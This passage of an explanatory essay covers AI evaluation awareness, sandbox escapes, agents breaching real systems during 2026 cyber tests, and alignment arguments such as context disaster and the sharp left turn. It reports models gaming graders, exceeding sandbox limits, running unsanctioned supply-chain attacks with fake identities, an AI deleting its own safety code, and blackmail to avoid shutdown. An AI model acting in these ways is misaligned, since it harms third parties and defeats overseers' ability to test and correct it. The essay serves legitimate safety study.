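In one test that tempts the model to falsify safety logs, metagaming fell from 54.9% of samples to 2.7% after later training, and misbehavior fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya cannot yet tell whether the model learned to behave well for good reasons or just stopped writing down its bad reasons. The same doubt applies to newer models. Forkast, a news site, reports that Apollo found voiced awareness of alignment tests in 43% of samples from an early version of GPT-5.5 but only 16% from GPT-5.6 Sol.

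Help Net Security reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) that Anthropic's latest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, voiced suspicion of being in a test more often than any other recent Claude model did. The two are versions of one underlying model.

Anthropic also looks for suspicion that a model doesn't voice. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal computation reviews each test transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means awareness of a test seems to have influenced a specific choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) compares the published rates: 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

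Rates from different measurements are hard to compare. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic found a rate of about 13% on one measure and 80% by the end of training on another. AISI recorded 36.3% when the model reasoned before answering and 26.5% when it didn't.

A model's failure to mention a test is also poor evidence that it doesn't suspect one. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) studied six models with public weights and found that their internal representations of being tested did not match what they said. Neither matched how much their behavior changed when researchers altered those representations. In one model family, the awareness was present before developers trained the model to follow instructions.

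### Whether awareness changes behavior

*The Evaluation Differential* (2026) formally proves that test scores alone can't show how differently a model would behave outside the test. Researchers therefore keep the test the same and try to change what the model believes about it.

The easiest way to check whether a model behaves differently in a test is to tell it that it is in one. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) did this with a task that tempts models to take a forbidden shortcut. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt included a line identifying the task as part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The same line lowered the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and the extra line may also have hinted at what the testers wanted. Fable 5.2 rarely cheated on most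 other tasks designed to tempt it, but it did cheat on an ordinary programming task with a flawed grader.

Researchers can also edit a model's written reasoning to add or remove statements that it is being tested. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn (2025), who leads Apollo Research, reports that removing such statements increased covert misbehavior and adding them reduced misbehavior.

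In a third technique, called steering, researchers find a pattern of internal activity that is stronger when the model seems to recognize a test, and suppress it while the model runs. Anthropic tried this on Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, the model said it suspected a test much less often and in some cases misbehaved more, but it remained at least as well aligned as earlier Claude models. Anthropic suspects that recognizing a test mainly reminds the model of its ethical principles, and doubts that the model was trying to fool anyone.

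Steering a model to suppress its awareness of being tested doesn't always increase misbehavior. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tried this on two models and found that neither showed more bias toward preserving itself.

Steering is also imprecise. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports that steering made a small Llama model worse at telling tests from real use, while random changes of the same size did not. But steering also slightly reduced the model's accuracy on general tasks, so some changes in its behavior may come from that loss. And if misbehavior does not increase, steering may have suppressed only part of the model's awareness that it is being tested.

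Anthropic ran its models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment for running programs safely. Most of the scenarios were impossible to solve without breaking out. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of them, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in only 3.1%. Since Mythos 5.2 is also the most suspicious of the three that it is being tested, some of the improvement might disappear in real use. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much would disappear.

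Awareness probably doesn't explain the whole improvement. Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 had similar internal awareness rates, 36% and 35%, yet Opus 5.5 broke the sandbox rules in only 3.3% of scenarios. The comparison is rough because Anthropic measured awareness and sandbox behavior in different tests.

### Tests that reached real systems

In several 2026 incidents, AI agents affected real systems during tests their developers had set up. On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model had breached three real organizations during cybersecurity tests. Malicious software from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency (*Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, July 2026).

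Anthropic later disclosed a fourth incident. In its alignment assessment of all four, Anthropic says that Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. The company then searched its records for similar cases. Claude reviewed 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged, and found no others as severe.

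These breaches are weak evidence of what Claude would knowingly do to a real organization, because it was told in its instructions that nothing was real. They show that a model can cause real harm without any plan to deceive, by trusting a false statement about its surroundings. Anthropic's guidelines for Claude recommend acting as if the consequences may be real even when Claude suspects a test.

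In 122 test runs with live internet access, AISI also found that agents took 19 actions testers had not allowed, spread over 10 runs. The agents' beliefs can't be inferred from this count, because an agent that takes an outside website for part of the simulation may act just like one that knows the website is real and ignores the limits.

In the largest incident, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a cybersecurity evaluation in July. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, published its investigation in August. It found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

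METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked. This suggests that they expected to be scored, but they could have expected that and still been wrong about whose computers they were attacking, or not cared. OpenAI's account, as reported in Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, describes the models as highly focused on solving the evaluation but does not conclude that they recognized they were being tested.

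An agent may correctly recognize a test and still be wrong to assume that its actions are harmless, because a test can have real victims. In September, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm caused by misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

### Making tests more lifelike

Building a test from real use can make it convincing. Williams and colleagues took ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a new model write the next reply. Automated graders then counted misbehavior in the replies. For the office assistant, this would mean giving a new version last month's emails without letting it send anything.

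GPT-5.2 showed nearly as little evaluation awareness in these simulated conversations as in real ones, with every rate within a factor of 2.6. When the real rate of a misbehavior changed by at least half between releases, the simulations correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. In the categories where they could be compared with a standard set of difficult prompts, the simulations were right 92% of the time and the prompts 54%.

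The largest error in predicting GPT-5.4's behavior concerned how often it would use the web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. Most of the largest errors seem to have come from differences between the simulated and real environments.

Tasks with tools are harder to simulate, because the new model may search a database or change a file in ways the old one never did. Letting it act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues had another model invent the tools' responses. When this simulating model had no extra help, a judge mistook the simulated session for the real one only 11.6% of the time. When it had the original code, records of past responses and read-only access to network services, the rate rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would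 give.

Even a perfect simulation of past use contains only situations like those that have already come up. Williams and colleagues note that a sample of a million conversations will probably miss a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million. No sample will include a real opportunity to seize control, because no earlier user has given a model one.

Testers have to invent such an opportunity. AISI's tests use a second model to play the user and the tools. If the tested model's output shows suspicion that the situation is a test, the second model can return to an earlier point in the conversation and continue differently. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that this might select conversations in which the suspicion is present but unstated, although they expect the effect to be small with current models. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*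 (2026) compares such simulations with real coding sessions, but the pool of about 3,000 sessions came from four researchers, so it may not represent ordinary users.

Developers could also try to change what a model believes about tests by training it on thousands of invented documents which claim that every test carries a certain label. The model might then mistake a test without the label for real use. Hua, Qin and colleagues (2025) showed in *Steering evaluation-aware language models to act like they are deployed* that documents can shape how a model behaves in tests. They trained a model on documents saying that it writes code in a particular style only during tests, and that a certain cue always marks a test. After some further training, the model used that style more in tests than in real use. Steering could then make it act as if in real use, even when the cue was present.

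However, a planted belief works only if the model keeps it despite everything else it sees. A capable model may notice that the test still looks like a test, and it may have read that developers plant such beliefs. If the developers release a version without the false belief, they have tested a different model from the one they release. If they release the version that has it, the model may mistake a real system that carries the label for a harmless simulation, and the Anthropic incidents show how serious that mistake can be.

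According to Kumari, Anthropic plans to keep making its tests more realistic and also to rely on evidence that doesn't depend on their realism, such as results from monitoring models after release.

### Mistakes in both directions

Current models recognize conventional tests well but identify real situations much less reliably. When Schoen and Nitishinskaya checked real ChatGPT use, they confirmed metagaming in about 0.03% of the model's replies, and none of the confirmed samples showed the model identifying the situation as real use.

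A system that is waiting for a real opportunity needs the second ability. Suppose it correctly identifies 99% of staged opportunities and 95% of real ones, roughly GPT-5.2's rates on ordinary transcripts. If only one opportunity in 1,000 is real, then out of a million opportunities it would judge about 9,990 staged ones and 950 real ones to be real. About 91% of the opportunities it judged real would be staged, so developers would probably catch it in a test before it acted on a real one.

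This protection depends on the system missing a few staged opportunities. If it identified 99.99% of them, only about 100 would look real to it, and it would be right about 90% of the time when it judged an opportunity to be real. Current benchmarks are too small to confirm that a model misses as few as 0.01% of tests. *EvalDetectBench* includes 413 test transcripts, and by the rule of three, a model that recognized all of them could still miss as many as 0.7% of tests.

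## New options that come with growing capability

Even a test that a model cannot tell from real use shows only what the model does with the options it has at the time. A model can gain options even when its environment stays the same. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and its successor GPT-6 Astra, on the same hacking challenges. Astra found and exploited several previously unknown flaws that Sol had missed, some of them in widely used software. Exploiting these flaws was an option only for Astra, although they were also present when Sol was tested.

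An option can also appear without a new model. AISI found that agents can solve harder tasks when testers let them use more computing power. If developers test the office assistant in one-hour sessions and a customer lets it run for a week, it may work out how to do things it never managed in a test.

A million clean tests of last year's assistant therefore put no statistical limit on what this year's will do, even if both receive the same invoices. The developers can rerun the tests on the new version, but this helps only if the tests give it a chance to use its new abilities. If the pretend bank is a simple spreadsheet, the tests won't reveal that the assistant can now break into banking software.

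### Two rules that fit the same training

Suppose the developers train the assistant on simulated months of bookkeeping, and a program scores the accounts at the end of each month. The assistant can check each invoice or only skim it. It might learn to serve the user or to maximize the score.

| Option | Value to the user | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A: check every invoice | 5 | 5 |
| B: skim the invoices | 2 | 2 |
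| C: alter the scoring program | 0 | 10 |

During training the assistant doesn't know how to alter the scoring program (option C), so it only chooses between A and B. Whether its rule is to serve the user or to maximize the score, it picks A every time. A later version has the same computer and invoices but is better at programming, and it sees how to do C. It still picks A if its rule is to serve the user, but now picks C if its rule is to maximize the score.

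More training of the same kind would not have helped, because every example compares A with B and none compares either with C. In general, adding one option to a set of n creates n new comparisons, none of which was in the training data.

The assistant might also have learned a mixture of the two rules, with weight w on the user and 1 − w on the score. A is worth 5 and B is worth 2 whatever w is, so the training records fit every value of w equally well. C is worth 10(1 − w), which is more than 5 whenever w is below one half. An assistant with w = 0.49 would therefore behave perfectly throughout training and cheat by choosing C as soon as it could.

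Developers who think of C in advance can stage it like any other edge case, but they can't safely stage the most extreme new option, a decisive strategic advantage.

### Context disaster

Yudkowsky named this kind of failure in *Context disaster*, an article for Arbital, a website where he wrote much of the early reference material on alignment. A context disaster happens when an AI behaves well while it is weak but fails to produce good outcomes once it is stronger. He was answering an objection, summarized by the philosopher John Danaher, that rigorous testing in a constrained environment should show whether an AI is safe.

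Yudkowsky accepts that tests of a weak AI can teach us something about a stronger one, even without a statistical guarantee. He asks how shocked people should be, on a scale from 1 to 10, if an AI's good behavior during development doesn't last. He writes that people who expect alignment to be difficult would say about 1.

He describes several ways this could happen, and calls the one closest to the bookkeeping example "more options, more problems". Let U be what the AI pursues, V what people value, and V₀ the value people would get without the AI. At first, the available option with the highest U has a V above V₀, so the AI is useful. Later the AI has more options, and the one with the highest U has a V below V₀. If the user would get a value of 1 by doing the books alone, the score-maximizing assistant goes from doing good (5) to doing harm (0), although its goal has not changed.

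This requires no deception. Until the assistant discovers C, it plans nothing worse than checking every invoice, so even developers who could read its plans perfectly would find nothing wrong. Yudkowsky distinguishes this from a treacherous turn, in which the AI behaves well while knowing that the outcome will not be what its programmers expect. He also describes designs that work until the AI thinks harder. For example, a system that weighs outcomes by their probability may act sensibly until it is clever enough to imagine extremely unlikely possibilities with enormous stakes, which then dominate its decisions.

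Safeguards can fail in the same way. In another of his examples, programmers install code that detects a certain kind of bad thought, suspends the AI and lets them edit its goals. The code works in every test. A more advanced version of the AI notices that this code can only get in the way of its current goals and deletes it, an option the weaker version had never considered.

Yudkowsky also argues that using a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people want, gets more dangerous as the range of options grows. The highest-scoring option is often one whose score overstates its value, and a wider search finds more of those. Suppose one option in 1,000 is like C, with a score of 10 and no value, while no accurately scored option gets above 5. An assistant that can think of 10 options has about a 1% chance of finding a C. With 1,000 options the chance is 63%, and with 10,000 it is above 99.9%.

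But a wider search can also lead to better choices. Suppose instead that each option's score is its true value plus an error, and that the value and error are independent and follow bell curves of similar width. The top-scoring option out of 1,000 is then worth about twice as much as the top-scoring option out of 10, although its score also overstates its value by more. So the argument depends on some options, however rare, having very large errors, and an option to tamper with the score is an obvious candidate.

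### Blocking one option at a time

Developers can penalize C once someone discovers it, but Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes how the assistant might then switch to a similar option that the penalty doesn't cover. Suppose the developers subtract 10 points whenever the assistant alters the scoring program, which reduces C's score to zero. If the assistant can also alter the bank statement that the program reads, for a score of 9, it will do that instead, because it is still looking for the option with the highest score.

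The article's example is an AI whose goal is to make people happy. At first it tells jokes and helps people take out the garbage. With more computing power, it thinks of giving them heroin. The programmers penalize this, and it considers cocaine. They penalize every known drug, and it starts planning research into a new one. They forbid it to administer any drug, and it plans to pay people to do so. After several more fixes, it goes back to taking out the garbage, and the problem seems solved. By the time it thinks of altering people's brains directly, it is too capable for the programmers to edit it against its will.

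A system will keep finding near-equivalents of the options its developers forbid only if three conditions hold. First, it must be searching for anything that achieves its goal. Second, the domain must be too complicated for people to list every near-equivalent. In tic-tac-toe, developers who forbid the center square can check that no other square plays the same role. Third, nobody can have an exact definition of what they want. Chess is complicated, but a chess program needs no endless patching because its developers can define a win exactly. Companies behave similarly when they respond to the closing of a tax loophole by finding a similar one.

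A list of examples labeled "not like this" has the same weakness as a list of penalties. It teaches the system to avoid the bad options people thought of, but the next gain in ability brings bad options they didn't think of. Arbital suggests letting an AI choose only from kinds of action that people have approved, rather than from everything they haven't forbidden.

Christiano objected in the comments that no sensible developer would build a system to maximize something with a few added exceptions, because this approach looks doomed from the start. He took the argument as a reason not to give AI systems explicit goals at all. Yudkowsky suspected that their real disagreement was about whether advanced systems will search a rich set of options for the one that maximizes something. He expected that even systems designed to do whatever their overseers would approve of would end up searching this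 way.

Language models so far partly support Christiano's view, since they contain no written formula for a goal. But developers train them on scores, and the models try shortcuts. AISI reports that every model it checked for cheating in tests attempted to cheat. This is far from maximizing a score regardless of the consequences, but it may be enough to make patching take a long time.

### The sharp left turn

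In a context disaster of the "more options" kind, the AI's goal stays the same as its abilities grow. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute goes further in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022) and predicts that the same growth will also destroy the restraints that developers trained into the system. He expects some AI to start working well in areas far beyond its training, such as physics, bioengineering and psychology, and calls this the "sharp left turn". He thinks the system's alignment won't carry over to those areas, even though its abilities will.

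He compares it to human evolution. Natural selection favored ancestors who enjoyed food and sex because these led to more descendants then. Humans later became clever enough to understand genetic fitness, but they did not adopt it as their goal, and they invented condoms. In the bookkeeping example, contraception corresponds to option C, because it scores high on pleasure and zero on reproduction, and earlier generations never had to choose or refuse it.

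Soares argues that many different tasks teach the same lessons about thinking accurately, because the same logic and facts underlie all of them. Nothing comparable pulls a system toward the goals its developers want, since accurate thinking is equally useful for any goal. Accurate thinking also works against some kinds of training. He expects training a system to accept being shut down to fail, because a system that has been shut down can't achieve much, whereas he expects a system taught not to convince itself that bad outcomes are unlikely to keep that lesson, because it helps with everything.

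He does not assume that the system improves itself. He points out that humans became far more capable than other animals without being able to redesign their own minds.

Critics answer that natural selection was not an intelligent designer, that humans may not have been so far above the evolutionary trend, and that our advantage over other animals may come mainly from culture, which AI systems would not gain a second time. Soares mentions these replies without arguing against them at length. He concedes that people who foresee a problem can adjust how they train AI systems, which natural selection could not do. This difference seems to be the weakest point in the comparison.

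Steven Byrnes reviews the debate in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, including the opposite claim that alignment carries over further than abilities do. He traces part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how much AI systems will act on their own and how much people will supervise them, and he ends up mostly pessimistic.

Evidence from current models can do little to settle this. Soares wrote in advance that a language model's good answers to moral questions would not reassure him, because he expects systems to do well on such measures before a sharp left turn. He could imagine changing his mind if systems passed certain levels of ability without one, but he could not specify the levels. He admits that skeptics may remain skeptical until it is too late, and calls this inconvenient.

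### Learning from each model's new options

The main reply to all these arguments is that ability grows in steps. Suppose version 2 of the assistant discovers that it can alter the scoring program, and does so. The developers notice, secure the program, and train version 3 on cases where it could alter a score and shouldn't. Version 3 will have new options, but it will already have learned that lesson when it meets them. Each version therefore has to handle only the options its predecessor lacked. Christiano's objection to Yudkowsky, that developers keep training AI systems as the systems become more intelligent, relies on this idea.

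Studying version 2 makes the gap smaller but doesn't close it, because version 2 cannot have revealed options it never had. Version 3 has to apply what it learned about altering scores to a new option, perhaps forging a bank statement. It is much more likely to do so if training taught it not to cheat than if training taught it not to touch one program.

The developers also have to notice what version 2 did. The models that AISI caught cheating did not reliably admit it when asked, and often didn't mention it in their written reasoning. The first use of a new option also has to be survivable, as an altered score is but a large enough theft might not be.

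Two tests from 2026 show developers and testers learning from earlier models in this way. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI used what it had learned to build one of them. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether the model attacks targets it isn't allowed to. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, Sol exceeded its limits in 48% of cases and Astra in none. Both were tested without the safeguards that OpenAI adds in real use.

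AISI also draws on past incidents. Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack during AISI's cyber testing, and by late September AISI had a simulated test for attacks of this kind. AISI says that information from earlier incidents is valuable and that its methods could work on a much larger scale. It also says testers must spot failures that no earlier model has shown, and calls this an urgent open question.

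### Options that open suddenly

Learning from each model works best if new options appear gradually, with weak attempts before strong ones. Some options have appeared this way. In spring 2026, AISI tested models on "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a small, undefended company network. GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10 attempts and a version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. Testers had time to study the attack while models still often failed at it.

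There was no such warning with a harder network. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong protections and no deliberately planted way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI expected no model released in 2026 to succeed. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on every attempt. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it completed, and the later GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts.

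Steady improvement can produce a jump like this, because a long attack works only if every step does. Suppose an attack has 20 steps. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time will complete the whole attack in about 1% of attempts. At 95% per step it completes 36%, and at 99% it completes 82%. Irregular's results are consistent with broad improvement and no single leap. Astra did better than Sol on easy, medium and hard challenges, but most of the medium and hard ones remained unsolved, and neither model solved any in the top category. Testers who measure success on separate steps may therefore be able to predict a new option while the complete attack still fails every time.

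The capabilities testers find also depend on how long they let a model run. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's break-ins took a median of 42.6 hours and had a median cost of $429. If AISI had stopped each run after a day, it would have missed at least half of them.

Zero Energy was in some ways easier to attack than a well-defended company. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and no human or AI defenders were watching the network. A mistake in the router settings let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against taking the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organization. But Sol had no successes in the same test, so these conditions don't explain the difference between the models.

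Developers also need time to turn one model's behavior into training for the next. AISI cites results suggesting that the length of the software tasks that models can complete has doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. At that rate, the length would more than double in the five months AISI took to build Zero Energy and grow about sevenfold in a year. AISI also found that growth on its own cyber tasks had sped up and that recent models exceeded its earlier trends. Ethan Perez and Neel Nanda have argued that people may be able to see a sharp left turn coming. The general trend in cyberattacks was easy to see in 2026, but AISI still misjudged when models would gain this particular option.

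### Whether Astra was more willing or only more able

On September 28, 2026, AISI published a comparison of three OpenAI models in simulated cybersecurity challenges. Without being asked, two of the models completed supply-chain attacks, in which the attacker slips malicious code into software that other people will install. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. Astra invented identities to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. Even after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra occasionally carried out complete attacks on simulated internet targets.

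These percentages depend on both how often a model tried and how often its attempts succeeded. If both models tried in 30% of runs, then Sol succeeded in 21% of its attempts and Astra in 97%, and the models differ only in ability. If both succeeded in half of their attempts, then Sol tried in about 13% of runs and Astra in 58%.

AISI's *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026) divides the attacks into stages. Astra took a range of unsanctioned actions at a higher rate than the older models. Since creating a fake identity takes less skill than getting malicious code past a reviewer, this suggests that Astra also tried more often. The stages are only a rough guide, because AISI defined them after seeing the results, tested GPT-5.5 on fewer runs, and saw models sometimes run out of budget partway through an attack.

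More attempted attacks would still not show that Astra's aims had changed. A model that takes whatever route seems likely to solve the challenge will attack more often once it can see how an attack would work. Like the score-maximizing assistant, such a model follows the same rule as before but has more options.

Astra also differed in that it often asked for permission before attacking. Neither older model ever did, though they attacked less and so had fewer occasions to ask. Astra received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgment, and it sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. It seems to have recognized that the attack needed consent, and then accepted very weak evidence of it.

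Some of the increase may also come from Astra's beliefs about whether it was in a simulation. AISI considers this simulation awareness the main limitation of its results, but still thinks Astra could possibly attempt such an attack outside a simulation.

OpenAI's evidence suggests that Astra was less willing than Sol to break rules. Besides running the test based on the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* also reports that Astra was much less likely to make unauthorized transactions or get around controls in realistic workplace settings. These results are probably more relevant than AISI's to something like the office assistant.

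A post on the forum LessWrong, *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, points out that flags for milder misbehavior were almost exactly as common in Astra as in Sol. It concludes that OpenAI suppressed particular bad behaviors without fixing their cause, and finds the pattern hard to explain otherwise. Another possible explanation is that serious and mild misbehavior have different causes and OpenAI dealt with only one.

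Still, Astra never went out of bounds on a test modeled on a known incident, but it went out of bounds more often than its predecessor on a different test. We would expect this if the nearest-unblocked-strategy argument is right, but also if Astra recognized OpenAI's test more easily. OpenAI lists evaluation awareness as a limitation of its results.

Testers could separate willingness from ability by giving Sol and Astra the same attack, ready to run with one command, and counting how often each uses it against a target outside its instructions. If Sol used it as often as Astra, Sol's better record in AISI's simulations would have come from a lack of skill.

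## Whether good behavior carries over without examples

An AI office assistant with a spotless record may still steal once it has the chance, and ordinary tests can't rule this out. But even if such a model could exist, training might not produce it. Srivastava's theorems, for example, rely on models designed to defeat the tester. More than one model can fit the training examples, and the inductive bias of training determines which one it produces. Optimists argue that this bias favors models that behave well everywhere.

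### Possible models and likely models

Suppose the assistant has learned one of two rules. Rule A is "never steal", and rule B is "never steal unless nobody can stop you". Someone could have stopped the assistant in every training example, so both rules fit all the examples equally well. By Bayes' theorem,

P(B | examples) / P(A | examples) = P(B) / P(A).

The likelihood of B relative to A is the same after training as before, and more examples of the same kind don't change it. The ratio therefore depends entirely on the learning method's inductive bias. The "saferous" argument shows that B is possible, but not that it is likely.

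A bias toward simplicity favors A over B. B requires everything A does, plus machinery to detect that nobody can stop the assistant and to change its behavior in response. Suppose a learning method halves a rule's probability for each extra bit needed to write the rule down. If B's extra condition takes 10 bits, B is about a thousandth as likely as A. Neural networks don't count bits, but the extra machinery would take up capacity that could otherwise improve the model's score.

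Simplicity is less reassuring if there are many possible conditions. If 500 different 10-bit conditions never arise in training, the 500 rules that contain them are together about half as likely as A. Most of these rules would be harmless because their conditions, such as "unless the invoice is in Etruscan", won't arise in real use either. The dangerous conditions are simple ones that never hold in training but sometimes hold in use.

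A deceptive model that can plan and has a goal extending beyond training can work out when to behave well, so it might not need a stored condition for this. Developers are already trying to teach models to plan. If goals that extend beyond training are also easier to learn than human values, as leogao suggests, a bias toward simplicity favors a deceptive model over an aligned one.

Many rules fit good behavior in training, and people want the model to learn one that also produces good behavior elsewhere. One participant in an online debate about the difficulty of alignment objected to this whole approach, because they saw no reason why the simplest rule, or the fastest one to compute, should be one that does.

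### Why good behavior might spread

People routinely trust each other in situations that nobody has rehearsed, as Carlsmith trusts his friend Bob. Another participant in the same debate saw this as evidence about learning in general. On this view, children start with only weak inborn tendencies and learn their values from limited experience, yet adults almost never turn out to have faked kindness for 25 years while waiting for a chance to kill the people around them.

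The first participant answered that hardly anyone gets the chance to gain enormous power through treachery, and that some of those who do get the chance take it. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* suggests that reluctance to risk what they have is also plausibly a large part of why people rarely try to take over the world. An AI system that was almost certain to succeed would not have that reason to hold back.

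Christiano is hopeful because acceptable behavior requires so little. In an exchange with Yudkowsky, he explained that a model only has to avoid failures that people can never recover from, so it can stay very far away from them. But developers must be able to tell models that do this from models that would fail catastrophically in some case, which may be one that nobody can set up as a test.

Yudkowsky expected trained models to have odd exceptions close to their normal behavior, much as image classifiers badly mislabel slightly altered photographs. He also thought that deferring to people is unnatural for a capable mind. He compared it to believing that 51 is prime. A mind could believe this, but almost everything else it learned about arithmetic would conflict with it, since 51 is 3 × 17. Christiano replied that developers can keep retraining on whatever unusual inputs come up, as long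 as no single failure is catastrophic.

Optimists also argue that a language model trained on much of the internet has already learned what trustworthy people are like, so further training might only have to select that character instead of building it case by case. Hubinger (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, describes an experiment that supports this. He and his colleagues trained a model on invented documents about an AI that flatters the system scoring its answers, including a list of its habits. They then trained the model to show some of those habits, and it picked up the others without being trained to show them. This character was bad, but he hopes good traits might spread in the same way.

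### Why it might not

The post written at Goodfire, which argued that models correct flawed abilities but not flawed goals, also argues, much as Soares does, that almost any task teaches clear thinking but good goals need deliberate training. A model trained by mistake on Spanish Wikipedia instead of weather data still learns something useful, but if developers reward the wrong conduct by mistake, nothing else in training pushes the model toward the right conduct.

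Such mistakes are likely because raters misjudge what good behavior looks like. Suppose they slightly prefer a reassuring report on the company's accounts to an accurate one. The highest-scoring assistant will then be one that reassures people rather than an honest one. Covering more situations wouldn't solve this, because the examples themselves reward the wrong behavior. According to the post, a model with real concern for others might also put effort into considering whether millions of math exercises are worth doing, and lose out to a model that just does them.

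This shows that training probably won't produce exactly the model its developers have in mind. But an assistant that slightly distorts its reports is still very different from one that seizes the company's bank accounts, and Christiano's wide margin is meant to allow for errors like the distorted reports. Deceptive alignment is the more serious objection. Hubinger points out that once a model fakes good behavior, training based only on results no longer shapes its goals, so they can remain bad or get worse.

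### Broadening the training set

In January 2026, alignment researcher Seth Herd proposed that developers cover more situations in training. He thinks the usual division of test cases into those inside and outside the training distribution is too crude, and that what matters is how far outside they are and in which respects.

Herd's laboratory trained networks to recognize everyday objects, such as forks. A network that has seen forks with three and five tines will probably recognize one with four, because four falls between the examples it was trained on. A fork with six tines is harder, and a two-tined wooden fork seen from below through a glass table is harder still. Herd compares this last case to training a chatbot and hoping it will behave well when it runs the world.

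He suggests adding more kinds of decisions to training, including whether to escape human control, what to do with an opportunity to run the world, and how to think about one's own goals. He also suggests varying details that shouldn't affect the decision, such as the setting and the length of the task. Robotics researchers did something similar when they randomized the colors, textures and furniture in a simulator, which helped their system fly in real buildings. A small share of such examples might be enough.

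The office assistant's developers could generate thousands of chances to steal, in different companies, currencies and languages. But their examples can cover the range around a new case only in some respects. They can train on English and Spanish invoices and expect the assistant to handle Portuguese ones well. They can't do the same for stakes, because all their examples are safe ones, and a real opportunity to seize control has far higher stakes than any of them.

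A reader asked Herd how anyone would identify the relevant dimensions, since text has no natural scale like the number of tines on a fork. Developers could measure how improbable an input is under the model, but that would only restate that the input is unfamiliar. Herd answered that he didn't know and didn't think anyone else did. He believes models represent abstract qualities such as honesty, but also narrower ones, such as honesty when someone can check. Training on examples of honesty might strengthen only the narrower one.

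Another reader pointed out that models work with thousands of dimensions, where intuitions from a flat map fail. If training covers 90% of the range on each of 100 independent dimensions, it covers only about 0.003% of the possible combinations. The objection is weaker if only a few dimensions affect the model's choice, but someone would still have to identify them.

Herd also sees ways his proposal could fail. Scenarios about running the world may look fake, and training on them could teach a model to behave well when it recognizes a test. If other training rewards a model for pursuing power, its later reasoning may override a few examples in which it declares that it would never do so. He does not claim to have solved the problem of deceptive models.

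### Training on advice and testing on temptation

Anthropic's Claude 4 models, released in 2025, sometimes misbehaved badly in fictional dilemmas. In one, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down in up to 96% of runs. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes the misbehavior mainly to safety training that consisted almost entirely of conversations in which the model had no tools. Good behavior in those conversations did not reliably carry over to tasks in which the model acted on its own.

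They then gave Claude Sonnet 4 extra training on different sets of examples and measured how often it misbehaved in three staged situations that tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. In one group of datasets, the model itself faced a temptation much like those in the tests and resisted it. In another, called "difficult advice", a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave advice. They measured the amount of training text in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

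| Extra training examples | Misbehavior in the tests |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Model resists temptations (30 million tokens) | 15% |
| Same, with ethical reasons (about 30 million) | 3% |
| Same, with more examples (about 85 million) | 1% |
| Model advises a user facing a dilemma (3 million) | about 1% |
| Advice, without a final rewriting step | 19% |

The advice examples worked as well as the largest set of temptations and used 1/28 as much text, although they never showed the model resisting a temptation of its own. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader assessment, in which another model tests for many kinds of misbehavior. Training directly on temptations barely improved results on that assessment.

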